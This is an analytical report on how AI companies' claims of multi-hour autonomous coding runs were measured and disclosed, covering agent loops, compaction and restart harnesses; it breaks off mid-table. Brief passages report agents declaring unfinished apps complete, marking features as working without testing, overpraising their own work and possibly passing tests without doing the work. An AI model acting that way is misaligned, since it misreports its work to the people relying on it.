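# Claims of multi-hour autonomous agent runs in 2025 and 2026 model launches

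## What an autonomous run is and what its hours count

Software companies now use "AI agent" to mean a language model that uses tools in a loop to reach a goal. A coding agent edits files, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. Since May 2025, the companies that sell these models have promoted new ones partly on how long they can work on software without a person. In an early case, the AI developer Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude 4* that Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, had tried Claude Opus 4 on a refactor (a reworking of existing code) of open-source software, with the refactor "running independently for 7 hours with sustained performance". Four months later, Nolan (2025) reported 30 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software*.

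The seven hours are presumably elapsed clock time, which includes any time the agent spent waiting for a slow test suite to finish or for someone to answer its question. Clock time doesn't measure how long an engineer would have needed for the refactor, or whether the result was any good.

### The agent loop

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, explains how this works in Codex, the company's coding agent. The model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools and runs the loop. When a person types a request, the harness adds standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a description of the working folder, and sends the whole text, called the prompt, to the model. The model takes in the prompt as tokens (word fragments represented as whole numbers) and generates new tokens one at a time. These form either a message for the person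 or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model makes a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and sends everything to the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call, which ends the loop and returns control to the person. Bolin calls the whole process, from the person's message to the end of the loop, a turn. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

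So a "continuous" run is a long series of short bursts of generation, with the model idle between them. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for their daily work. In a typical pass through the loop, the model received about 119,000 tokens of history and 875 new tokens, and wrote 214. On average, the model generated for 11.5 seconds per pass and the tools ran for 16.8 seconds. At that pace, a seven-hour run takes roughly 900 passes.

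The prompt grows as the harness appends to it, but the model's context window limits its length. The window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once, counting both input and output. A long run can fill the window several times, and each time the harness has to replace the history with something shorter, which engineers call compaction.

### Four ways to measure one run

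Suppose an engineer starts an agent at 8:00 on moving a billing service to a new database. At 11:00 she answers a question about old invoices. At 15:00 she notices that the agent has changed the wrong table, and tells it so. Between noon and 16:00 the agent has two helper agents working alongside it, one on tests and one on documentation. Everything stops at 18:00. A skilled engineer would have needed 24 working hours for the same job. (The run is invented.)

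| Measure | What it counts | The billing run |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Clock time from the start of the run to its end | 10 hours |
| Unattended time | The longest stretch in which no person gave any input | 4 hours |
| Agent-hours | Elapsed hours added up over all agents working in parallel | 18 hours |
| Human time | How long a skilled person would need for the same task | 24 hours |

All four figures would stay the same if the new service crashed at 18:05 and the engineer threw the code away.

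Measuring unattended time requires deciding what counts as human input. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) times each Claude Code turn from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it. Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action, but an approval doesn't end a turn under this definition, so a user could be approving actions throughout a single turn. Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A more capable model may finish the same work sooner, and helpers working in parallel also shorten turns, while harder tasks lengthen them.

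METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures how long its test tasks take humans by paying skilled professionals to attempt them, generally with the same instructions as the agents, and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. These professionals have no prior familiarity with the tasks, so the figures probably overstate the time an expert in that kind of work would need, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR's "time horizon" is expressed in these human hours, and METR (2026) warned that it is not the length of time an AI can work independently. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully. Fewer elapsed hours are therefore usually better for the same finished job, although launch announcements encourage readers to see more hours as better.

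Agent-hours are the easiest of the four to inflate. Sixteen agents working in parallel for 10 hours make 160 agent-hours, but only 10 hours have elapsed and no agent has worked for longer than that. METR makes a similar distinction for tasks. It treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. Debugging a complex system can't be divided this way when each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only in light of the previous ones. The difference matters more as the number of agents grows. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a late-2026 model, advertises a lead agent that can coordinate more than a thousand subagents (agents it starts for parts of the job). A thousand of them working for 10 hours would make 10,000 agent-hours.

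### Where the hours go

Elapsed time has three parts:

**elapsed time = tokens generated ÷ generation speed + time in tools + waiting**

*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar sum. For each pass, it adds the model's time to the time of the slowest tool call, because calls issued together can run at the same time and the harness waits for the last one to finish. The sum does not include time taken by people.

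The length of a run depends partly on how fast the model generates text. If a 10-hour run consists of 6 hours of generation, 3.5 hours of tool use and half an hour of waiting, the same model generating 2.5 times faster would do the same work in 6.4 hours, because generation would take only 2.4 hours. At half the original speed, the run would take 16 hours. Duration is therefore a questionable sign of how long a model can keep working on a task, since a company could report a more impressive number by putting its model on slower servers.

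Customers can buy the factor of 2.5 as fast mode. Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation describes up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second from the same model, with no change in its capabilities. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $80 per million output tokens in fast mode and $40 at standard speed. Fast mode doesn't shorten the delay before the first token, so 6.4 hours is a best case. Anthropic's guide for Claude Code users recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks, where a quick response matters less, so the runs in announcements may well have used standard speed by choice.

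Ordinary differences in speed also change the total. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median speed was 46.8 tokens per second for Claude and 33.9 for Codex, counting the delay before the first token. At those speeds, Claude would produce about a million tokens in six hours, and Codex would take 8.3 hours to produce the same number. Codex also slowed down as its prompt grew, from about 43 tokens per second with a short history to about 29 near 185,000 tokens, so the later hours of a run may produce less text than the early ones.

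How much a faster model shortens a run depends on how much of the run is generation in the first place, and published measurements are all over the place:

- The model accounted for 71–98% of running time across the benchmarks in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026).
- Local tools took 39% of the time on coding tasks in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026).
- Tools took about 60% of the time that agents spent on requests in the daily use that Zhu and colleagues recorded. Calls of more than a minute were 4% of all tool calls but 85% of tool time.
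- A research agent whose runs could last several hours spent 90% of its time on the experiments it had started, according to *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026).

These results are compatible because the tasks differ. The clearest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who ran 18 long software tasks with the same model and harness. Tools took 3.6% of the time on one task (a decoder for compressed files) and 74% on another. If each run had lasted 10 hours, all spent on either tools or generation, generating at 2.5 times the speed would have cut the first to 4.2 hours and the second to 8.4.

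The same researchers then shortened the tool time. Their program predicts the agent's next tool call and runs it early in an isolated copy of the workspace. It keeps the result only if the agent makes that call and nothing the call depended on has changed. Across the 18 tasks, this made progress 1.27 times faster on average, and 2.07 times faster on the task with the most tool time, even though the main model generated no faster. The hidden tests gave the same outcomes as before.

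Hardware also affects how long a run takes. *OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), a test of agents that build apps for the OpenHarmony operating system, reports clock time but treats it as comparable only within one environment, since the load on a build server can change it. METR doesn't publish how long agents take on its tasks, because the time varies greatly with the company that serves the model and with the exact setup. Comparing launch figures from two companies has the same problem, and even less is known about the conditions of those runs.

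Elapsed time also includes waiting. The average session in Zhu and colleagues' data lasted 8.2 hours, of which the model generated for 16 minutes and the tools ran for about 24. Nearly all the rest was time before a person's next message, mostly in a minority of sessions that people left open for hours or days (the median session lasted five minutes). Elapsed time alone doesn't distinguish such a session from eight hours of autonomous work. Some waiting doesn't involve people. On the software tasks in *AgentCgroup* (2026), starting the agent and its isolated environment took 31–48% of the total time. Start-up should take up a much smaller share of a ten-hour run, unless the harness keeps restarting the agent or its environment.

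### What to ask of a claimed duration

A run's reported hours are hard to interpret without knowing how the time was measured, what the task was, what help people gave and what the run produced. *Rakuten accelerates development with Claude Code*, a customer story that Anthropic published after the launch, partly answers these questions for the seven-hour run. The seven hours were elapsed time in a single run. The task was to add a particular method for extracting activation vectors (a language model's internal numerical states) to vLLM, an open-source library of 12.5 million lines. Kenta Naruse, the engineer who set the task, wrote no code during the run but "provided occasional guidance". The story doesn't say when he gave it, so the longest stretch without him is unknown. It also gives no estimate of human time.

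The new code reached 99.9% numerical accuracy against a reference method. This is decent evidence that it computes the right thing, but it doesn't show whether vLLM's maintainers would want it in their library.

A run's duration helps least with the question about results. *OpenHarmony Bench* points out that a configuration that fails early can look fast. By the same logic, one that keeps repeating itself without progress can look persistent. Yu's long tasks come from *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 jobs meant to need hours of sustained progress. Attempts averaged 27.2 million tokens, most of them probably the same history fed back into the model on each pass. The best coding agents of the time solved fewer than 30% of the tasks.

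## What the launch announcements said and disclosed

When Claude Opus 4 launched in May 2025, only one clause mentioned Rakuten's seven-hour refactor, and the details came out later. Anthropic itself said less precisely that the model could "work continuously for several hours" on tasks with thousands of steps. The seven-hour figure came from Rakuten, a customer with early access. In several later launches, the company launching the model also made a general statement, and someone else gave a more striking figure.

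In September 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding agents. OpenAI said in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) that during testing it had seen the model "work independently for more than 7 hours at a time" on large, complex tasks and finish with a successful implementation. OpenAI didn't name a task or explain how success was judged.

The same announcement has better data on long turns. OpenAI sorted its employees' turns by the number of tokens the model generated. In the top tenth, GPT-5-Codex spent twice as long as GPT-5 on reasoning, editing and testing. In the bottom tenth, it used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5. OpenAI could presumably have used these records to report how long the long turns usually lasted, but it published only the comparison with GPT-5.

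### Three versions of the 30 hours

Two weeks later Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its 30 hours reached the public in three versions, and they don't claim the same thing.

Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* that it had observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step tasks". It didn't define "focus", and it didn't explicitly claim in that sentence that nobody intervened or that the results were good.

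Further down the page, Anthropic quoted 13 early customers, only one of whom gave a number of hours. That customer credited the model with "30+ hours of autonomous coding" and wrote that it freed engineers to tackle months of architectural work in much less time. The word "autonomous" first appears in this quote, and the customer didn't specify a task. The customer may have meant one 30-hour run or several shorter runs totaling 30 hours.

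Reporters were told about a specific task. Slashdot's *New Claude Model Runs 30-Hour Marathon To Create 11,000-Line Slack Clone* (2025) summarises an article in The Verge, which said the model ran by itself for 30 hours, built a chat application similar to Slack or Teams in about 11,000 lines of code, and stopped when it had finished. Nolan reported Anthropic's claim that the model had needed "minimal oversight", and also wrote that Opus 4 could work autonomously for only seven hours. The seven-hour figure came from one customer's run, and Anthropic's announcement of Opus 4 had not presented it as a limit.

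Slashdot readers asked where the code was, whether the app handled user registration, moderation or video calls, and whether it was secure. They disagreed about whether 11,000 lines was suspiciously few for a Slack clone or about twice what it needed. One reader found no details of the app's quality and concluded that the output was garbage. That goes too far, since companies keep plenty of decent code private, but the reader was right that there was nothing to inspect. Another thought the achievement was that the model worked on a single task for 30 hours, regardless of the result, which is close to Anthropic's own claim.

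### What 11,000 lines account for

Writing 11,000 lines in 30 hours comes to about 367 lines an hour. If a line averages ten tokens and the model generates 60 tokens a second, the finished code is 110,000 tokens long and the model could write it out once in about half an hour. Even at 15 tokens a line and 30 tokens a second, this would take about an hour and a half, or 5% of the run.

The agent therefore spent most of the 30 hours on something else. Much of that may have been good engineering, because an agent also has to plan, read its own files, run tests and replace code that didn't work. At the pace of the everyday sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, an agent would make about 3,800 passes through the loop in 30 hours and produce about 817,000 tokens of output, more than seven times the length of the finished app.

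At the other extreme, a model that generated 60 tokens a second without a pause would have written 6.5 million tokens, or 59 times the length of the app. At Sonnet 4.5's launch price of $15 per million output tokens, that would have cost just under $100, plus the cost of rereading the history. A token count from Anthropic would have narrowed this range considerably, and with a log, readers could have seen how much of the time the agent spent waiting or repeating work without making progress.

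A log can show that a model worked for much less time than its run lasted. In *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, msuiche reports that a session of four and a half hours with a later Claude model contained two short bursts of work and was otherwise idle. The 38 minutes in the title covers only the time spent working. msuiche also reports that the kernel (the core of an operating system) started up and passed its own self-tests but couldn't run any outside program.

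### From a day to a thousand agents

In November 2025 OpenAI raised its figure to a day, reporting in *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) that it had seen the new model "work on tasks for more than 24 hours" in internal evaluations. It added that the model will keep revising its work, fix test failures and "ultimately deliver a successful result". That can't be true in general, because the same announcement gives the model 58.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, which means it failed about four in ten of them. OpenAI probably meant only the long runs it had observed.

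The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* notes that OpenAI shared no details of the workloads. OpenAI published a video of the model refactoring the command-line version of Codex, but trimmed and sped it up, so viewers can't time the work. OpenAI also didn't identify the refactoring as one of the 24-hour runs.

It's also unclear how much of the increase came from the model. OpenAI credited compaction, which it had trained the model to use. But it also introduced an "Extra High" effort setting, in which the model thinks for longer, and used that setting for its published benchmark results. If the 24-hour runs used it too, some of the extra hours came from the setting. At medium effort, the new model did better than its predecessor on a standard coding benchmark with 30% fewer thinking tokens, which should make an ordinary run shorter.

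The Chinese developer Z.ai launched GLM-5.1 in the spring of 2026. VentureBeat reported that Z.ai had designed it to work alone for "up to eight hours on a single task", well short of what Anthropic and OpenAI had already claimed. But Z.ai published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so anyone with enough hardware could test the claim. Lou, one of the company's leaders, wrote that "autonomous work time may be the most important curve after scaling laws" (the regular gains that models make from more computing power and data). Lou added that GLM-5.1 would be the first point on the autonomous work time curve that the open-source community could verify for itself.

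Lou also said that agents could take about 20 steps by the end of 2025 and that GLM-5.1 could take 1,700. Anthropic had claimed thousands of steps for Opus 4 in May 2025, so either the two companies count steps differently or Lou meant only open models.

The eight-hour demonstration was a Linux-style desktop that runs as a web application, with a file browser, a terminal, a text editor and some games. Z.ai also reported intermediate scores for a separate task, making a database search faster. The search handled 6,400 queries per second after 90 rounds of changes, 13,400 by round 240 and 21,500 at the end of 655 rounds. Such scores are the most useful kind of evidence in any of these launches, because they show that the later part of the run still achieved something. On a test of speeding up machine-learning code, GLM-5.1 kept improving past 1,000 turns of tool use and reached a 3.6-fold speed-up,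 while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 4.2-fold.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it wrote that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "can work autonomously for longer than any previous Claude models". Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for approved users. Anthropic did not state a maximum run time, but its examples included durations. Stripe, a payments company, reported that Fable 5 had carried out a migration across a 50-million-line codebase in a day. Mythos 5 did "over a week of largely autonomous work" in genomics, where it assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species and trained a model to find cells that do the same job in different species.

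Anthropic wrote that this model, with "only high-level human input", beat one recently published in *Science* that was 100 times larger. The company said it intended to publish the results in the coming months, and until it does, outsiders can't check them. Fable 5 customers couldn't easily repeat the run either, because at launch the safeguards sent most biology requests to an older model.

The longest run claimed for a single named customer came with Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. TechSpot reported that Ramp, which sells expense-management software, had run the model for 38 hours on a machine-learning task. The model reversed an earlier conclusion, launched six experiments and produced findings and recommendations. The reversal is a good sign, since an uncorrected early mistake could undermine all the later work in a long run. But six experiments in 38 hours is about one every six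 hours, and if each involved training a model, the agent may have spent most of the run waiting for them. TechSpot didn't report the findings or whether Ramp acted on them.

It also doesn't include a cost, but the prices allow a rough guess. TechSpot lists $50 per million output tokens, $12.50 per million tokens to store new text for reuse and $0.25 per million to reread stored text. At the pace of Zhu's everyday sessions, a 38-hour run would take about 4,800 passes and cost roughly $260, more than half of it for rereading the history. A run that mostly waited for experiments would have cost less, and a run with several agents would have cost more.

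Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September and described the scale of its software work in lines of code. Neither StartupCafe's *Google anunță modelul de inteligență artificială Gemini 4 Argon* nor Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* gives a number of hours for that work. Google said Argon agents were helping to move its software from C and C++ to Rust, in projects that reached 800,000 lines or more, the largest being the kernel of its Fuchsia operating system. It added that such rewrites go through automated and manual audits, testing and verification before it uses them in production.

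Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) reported that the new models had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Sonnet 4.5's figure was also 30 hours, but Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* explains that 1,000 agents shared the work on the proof. Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo* describes the longest software run in the launch coverage. It reports that one engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 agents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days without a break. The resulting system starts up on a laptop and has its own kernel, drivers, windows and installer.

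If all 1,000 agents worked throughout, the operating system took at least 192,000 agent-hours and the proof 30,000. These figures aren't comparable to Rakuten's seven hours, which was the length of a single session.

The table lists each claim as the company, its customer or the press stated it. "None" in the last column means the source disclosed no cost, logs, code, number of attempts or account of human input.

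| Date | Model and claim | Who observed it | Task named | Result named | Cost, logs, code, attempts, human input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4: 7 hours "independently" | Rakuten, via Anthropic | Open-source refactor | "Sustained performance" | None at launch; a later customer story mentions occasional guidance |
| 15 Sept 2025 | GPT-5-Codex: more than 7 hours | OpenAI, "during testing" | None | "Successful implementation" | None |
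| 29 Sept 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: "maintaining focus" for more than 30 hours | Anthropic | None | None | None |
| 29 Sept 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: "30+ hours of autonomous coding" | A customer, via Anthropic | None | None | None |
| 29 Sept 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 30 hours | Anthropic, via Slashdot and Nolan | Chat app similar to Slack | About 11,000 lines | "Minimal oversight" |
| 19 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: more than 24 hours | OpenAI, "internal evaluations" | None | "A successful result" | None for these runs; an edited video of a refactor |
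| Spring 2026 | GLM-5.1: up to 8 hours | Z.ai, via VentureBeat | Linux-style desktop | Working web application | Public model weights; step counts for other tasks |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5: a migration in a day | Stripe, via Anthropic | Migration in a 50-million-line codebase | Finished migration | None |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5: over a week, "largely autonomous" | Anthropic | Genomics research | Model that beat a published one | "High-level human input"; publication to follow |
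| Sept 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1: 38 hours | Ramp, via TechSpot | Machine-learning task | Six experiments, recommendations | None in this account |
| Sept 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon: no duration | Google, via StartupCafe | Moving code to Rust | Projects of over 800,000 lines | Automated and manual audits |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2: eight days | Anthropic, via Punto Informatico | Prototype operating system | Starts up on a laptop | One engineer's assignment; over 1,000 agents; a video |
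| 9 Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2: 30 hours | Anthropic | Formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Finished formalization | 1,000 agents; minimal human intervention, per Punto Informatico |

Anthropic disclosed more about an earlier run at the same proof. Its *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a team of agents took a little under two weeks and produced about six billion output tokens. That much output would cost $300,000 at Fable 5.1's list price, and a single agent writing 60 tokens a second would need more than three years to produce it.

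Anthropic also cited two checks that support the result. Lean, a program that checks proofs, accepted the proof using only Lean's three standard axioms, so the agents hadn't filled a gap by assuming something. A separate comparison confirmed that they had proved Fermat's theorem rather than an easier statement that resembles it. A chat app can't be checked this way, but its maker can at least publish the code.

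### Why a longest run says little about a typical one

A company that reports the longest run it has observed is reporting a maximum, and a maximum grows with the number of attempts. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to break down in every minute of a run, however long it has already worked, and that its runs last *m* hours on average. If the company tries *n* times, then

**expected longest run = m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)**

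With an average of 4 hours, the longest of 10 runs should last about 12 hours, the longest of 100 about 21, and the longest of 1,000 about 30. A better agent that averages 8 hours but gets only 10 attempts should reach about 23. The weaker agent would then have the more impressive launch. (Real agents don't break down at a constant rate, but the longest run grows with the number of attempts in any case.)

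Success rates are just as hard to infer, because none of the announcements from Opus 4 to Fable 5 gives the number of attempts behind its longest run. An agent that completes a job like the chat app once in 50 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100. The company could then truthfully report that the agent built the app, even though a customer's single attempt would probably fail. The number of attempts might be small, since few people set an agent a 30-hour job, or it might be in the hundreds across a company's staff and early customers.

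The company chooses which customers to quote, so their figures go through a second selection. That makes it risky to read a trend into figures of 7 hours in May 2025, 30 in September and 38 a year later. Better models probably explain much of the increase, but more testers, larger tasks and a stronger wish to beat the last number would also raise the figures.

The companies can fairly reply that a model that loses track of its task after an average of 45 minutes can't make a 30-hour run, however often anyone tries. By the formula, even a billion attempts would give an expected longest run of only about 16 hours. One real 30-hour run is therefore decent evidence that the agent averages at least a few hours on tasks of that kind, provided that it made progress the whole time. The evidence is weaker if the harness kept restarting the agent from saved notes, because the harness is then partly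 responsible for the length of the run.

*Working at the frontier*, a customer story from Anthropic dated July 2026, includes an account from Alberti of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. He said he asked Fable 5 at bedtime to keep working until morning, and woke to find that it had worked for eight hours and made real progress, which he hadn't seen before. This is a customer's anecdote on a seller's website, but it describes progress as well as running time. The story also reports that Fable 5 scored about 30% on the hardest part of Cognition's own coding benchmark, against about 10% for the previous Opus model.

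Buyers need completion and success rates, and GitLab (2026), a Google launch partner, published several. It reported that Argon "completed" 93.3% of the tasks in its internal benchmark and "resolved" 73.3% with changes that passed the benchmark's tests. GitLab doesn't explain the difference, but most likely the agent finished about a fifth of the tasks with incorrect code. A launch claim that counts hours until the agent stops would include those runs.

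### From the model's hours to the team's months

By 2026 the claims had begun to shift from the hours a model worked to the time people would have needed for the same work. The Opus 4 announcement gave only the model's hours. A Sonnet 4.5 customer cited both, giving 30 hours for the model and months for engineers. For Fable 5, the human time became the main figure. Stripe's migration took a day and, Anthropic wrote, "would otherwise have taken a whole team over two months by hand".

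This kind of claim is better in one respect, because running slowly doesn't make a model look more capable, but it's harder to check. Nobody did the migration by hand, so the two months are an estimate, and Anthropic doesn't explain who made it or how. It also doesn't give the size of the team. Five people work about 1,700 hours in two months and ten people about 3,500, so the total human time could easily be off by a factor of two even if the two-month estimate is right.

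The 50 million lines are the whole codebase, and the migration may have changed only a small part of it. The kind of change also matters. OpenAI cites an example from its own refactoring tests, a change to Gitea, an open-source program for hosting code, that touched 232 files and 3,541 lines to pass one variable through the application. A team can spend weeks on work like this mainly because there is so much of it, and the team could divide most of it up. If Stripe's migration was similar, it was closer to METR's thousand one-hour problems than to one two-month problem. It would still be valuable to Stripe, but it would show less about how long the model can pursue one line of thought.

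It's also unclear whether the one-day figure for Stripe's migration includes review. Google's account of its Rust rewrites suggests that a good deal of checking follows once the agents have finished. If Stripe's engineers spent two weeks reviewing the migration, the fair comparison would be two weeks and a day against two months, which is still a large saving.

Other claims use human time even more loosely. TechSpot reported that Fable 5.1 found the cause of a rare software crash that had gone unexplained for four to five years at Millennium, an investment firm. That is how long the problem stayed open, and people may have spent only a few days working on it. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic wrote of "otherwise-infeasible software migrations", a phrase that includes no human time for comparison.

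Anthropic timed the same job twice only in the two Fermat runs. The first took a little under two weeks and the second took 30 hours, about a tenth of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the models differed, the number of agents may have differed, and the later agents may have had the earlier proof to learn from. Still, Anthropic presented the shorter run as the achievement.

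## How a run continues past memory limits and mistakes

A run of many hours overflows the model's context window. In the everyday sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, each pass through the loop added roughly 1,000 tokens to the history. At that pace, a seven-hour run adds almost a million tokens and a 24-hour run about three million. The seven-hour run would fill a 200,000-token context window four or five times.

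A long run also gives the agent more chances to make a mistake that spoils all the later work. Developers have several methods for handling memory limits and mistakes, and some of them lengthen a run without improving the model.

### Compaction

OpenAI credited compaction for the runs of more than 24 hours that it reported for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In OpenAI's description, a run goes through a cycle:

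1. The history grows until it approaches the limit of the context window.
2. Codex automatically shortens the history, keeping what seems most important.
3. The model carries on in a fresh window that begins with the shortened history.
4. The new window fills up and Codex shortens the history again, until the model finishes the task.

Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens and each compaction cuts the history to 20,000 (both figures are invented). A 24-hour run at the everyday pace would then need about 16 compactions. If a detail from the first hour has a 95% chance of surviving each one, it has only a 44% chance of surviving all 16.

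Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post about its hosted service for long runs, describes compaction as one of several methods that involve irreversible decisions about what to keep. These decisions are difficult because nobody knows in advance which details the agent will need. For example, the engineer with the billing service answered a question about old invoices at 11:00. A compaction at 13:00 might drop her answer because the agent was busy with something else by then. When the agent got to the invoices at 16:00, it would have to ask her again or guess.

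Anthropic's hosted service therefore keeps a complete log of the run outside the context window. Compaction still removes old messages from the window, but the harness can later fetch any part of the log, such as the events just before a particular action. The agent can recover lost messages this way if something prompts it to look, but an agent with no trace of the engineer's answer in its window may not know there is anything to look for.

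Any harness can do a basic form of compaction by asking the model to summarise its history. OpenAI claims more for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it calls its first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows, but it doesn't explain the training. Most likely OpenAI gave the model tasks that spanned several windows and rewarded good final results, so the model learned what to keep and how to continue from a shortened history.

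That would be an advantage, but its size is unknown. OpenAI ran all the benchmarks in its announcement with compaction on, and the announcement doesn't compare the trained model with one that worked from ordinary summaries.

Anthropic found that how well a method works can depend on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached its own estimate of its context limit, a behavior engineers call "context anxiety". Rajasekaran (2026), a member of Anthropic's Labs team, reports in *Harness design for long-running application development* that compaction alone wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5 to perform well on long tasks, so the team used context resets instead. A reset clears the window and starts a new agent with a written handover from the old one. Resets use extra tokens and time, and they work only if the handover contains everything the new agent needs.

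When Anthropic ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer showed the habit, and the resets had become "dead weight". Rajasekaran removed them and used compaction to manage the growing history.

Sonnet 4.5 is also the model that Anthropic claimed ran for 30 hours. If compaction alone wasn't enough for it to do strong work on long tasks, that run probably depended a good deal on the harness, which the launch announcement didn't describe.

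Developers can also slow the growth of the history so that the harness compacts it less often. AI Engineer (2026), in the write-up of a conference talk, describes agents that write a short program to make a series of tool calls, so that only the final result enters the window. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes removing old tool results from the window and giving parts of the work to subagents with their own windows. With Claude Opus 4.6, subagents improved results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs, a modest gain on a type of task that should be easy to divide.

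### Notes, feature lists and commits

The alternative to squeezing everything through the window is to write it down somewhere else. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a long run to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5, running in a loop across several windows with compaction, couldn't build a production-quality web app from a short request such as "build a clone of claude.ai". It failed in two ways:

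- The agent tried to build the whole app at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. The next session had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the app to work again.
- Later in the project, a new session would find that much of the app already existed and declare the job finished.

Anthropic's solution was to use an "initializer" agent only in the first session. This agent writes a start-up script, a progress log and a list of features, and saves them in a first code commit. For the clone of claude.ai, the list had more than 200 features. Each entry describes one thing a user can do, gives the steps for testing it and records whether it works. Every feature starts marked as failing.

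The agent begins each later session by reading the progress log and commit history. It then works on a small part of the project, updates the notes and leaves the code tidy enough for another developer to start on something new. The list gives the agent a manageable piece of work and makes it less likely to mistake a half-built app for a complete one. If the agent breaks the app in one session, it can use the commits to return to the last working version in the next.

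The weak point is that an agent wrote the list. If the agent leaves out a feature, later sessions may never build it, and the run can still end with every item marked as working. The run can also end this way if a session marks a feature as working without testing it properly.

Records outside the model also protect a run against crashes. In Anthropic's hosted service, the harness saves each event to the log as it happens. If the harness crashes, a replacement reads the log and resumes from the last event. If the isolated environment that holds the code fails, the harness returns a failed tool call to the model, which can then request a new environment. An eight-day run could therefore continue even if both the harness and the environment failed along the way.

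Some models gain more from notes than others. When it launched Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that access to persistent files improved the model's performance in Slay the Spire, a deck-building card game, three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often.

Anthropic didn't give scores or the number of games. If the files raised Opus 4.8's score from 100 to 102 and Fable 5's from 100 to 106, the claim would be true even though the files barely helped either model. The test is also weak evidence about software work, where the notes have to describe a growing body of code. Still, it suggests that newer models are better at writing useful notes or at using them, which should help in any run too long for the context window.

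### Loops that restart the agent

A turn can end because the agent has finished, but also because it has given up or stopped to report progress. A developer who doesn't want to be there for this can put a second loop around the agent loop:

1. A script starts the agent with fixed instructions: read the plan, do the next unfinished item, run the tests and save the result.
2. The agent works until it stops.
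3. The script checks whether the agent has met the goal, for example whether all the tests pass.
4. If it hasn't, the script starts the agent again, often with an empty window.

Rajasekaran mentions a popular version called the "Ralph Wiggum" method, which uses scripts or hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points) to keep an agent going. Codex's /goal command likewise keeps the agent working towards a goal the user has stated. According to *Long-running Agents*, a developer can get a basic version of this pattern running in one evening with a short script and a structured text file, and most of what Google and Anthropic have added makes it recoverable, secure and easy to monitor at scale.

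These loops make elapsed time even less informative. A script that restarts an agent whenever it stops can run for a month with a poor model, as long as someone pays for the tokens. What ends the run is the check in step 3. If the check is the agent's own opinion, the run may end too early, as it did when Anthropic's agents declared half-built apps finished. If the check is a test that the agent can't pass, the run continues until the money or somebody's patience runs out. (An agent may also find a way to pass the test without doing the work.)

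### Planning, coding and checking agents

Checking is hard to leave to the agent that wrote the code. Rajasekaran found that agents tend to praise their own work confidently, even when a person can see that it's mediocre. He therefore built a harness with three agents:

- The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification.
- The generator writes the code, one feature at a time in the first version.
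- The evaluator opens the running app in a browser, clicks through it like a user and grades it. If any grade falls below a threshold, the generator has to try again.

The generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on how to judge whether a feature was done before the generator wrote any code for it. They set 27 criteria for one part of the job, a level editor for games.

Rajasekaran compared this harness with a single agent by having each use Opus 4.5 to build a program for making retro video games. He later tested a simplified harness with Opus 4.6 on building a music production program that runs in a browser.

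| Set-up and task | Model | Elapsed time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, game maker | Opus 4.5 | 20 minutes | $9 | Looked fine, but the game didn't respond to the controls |
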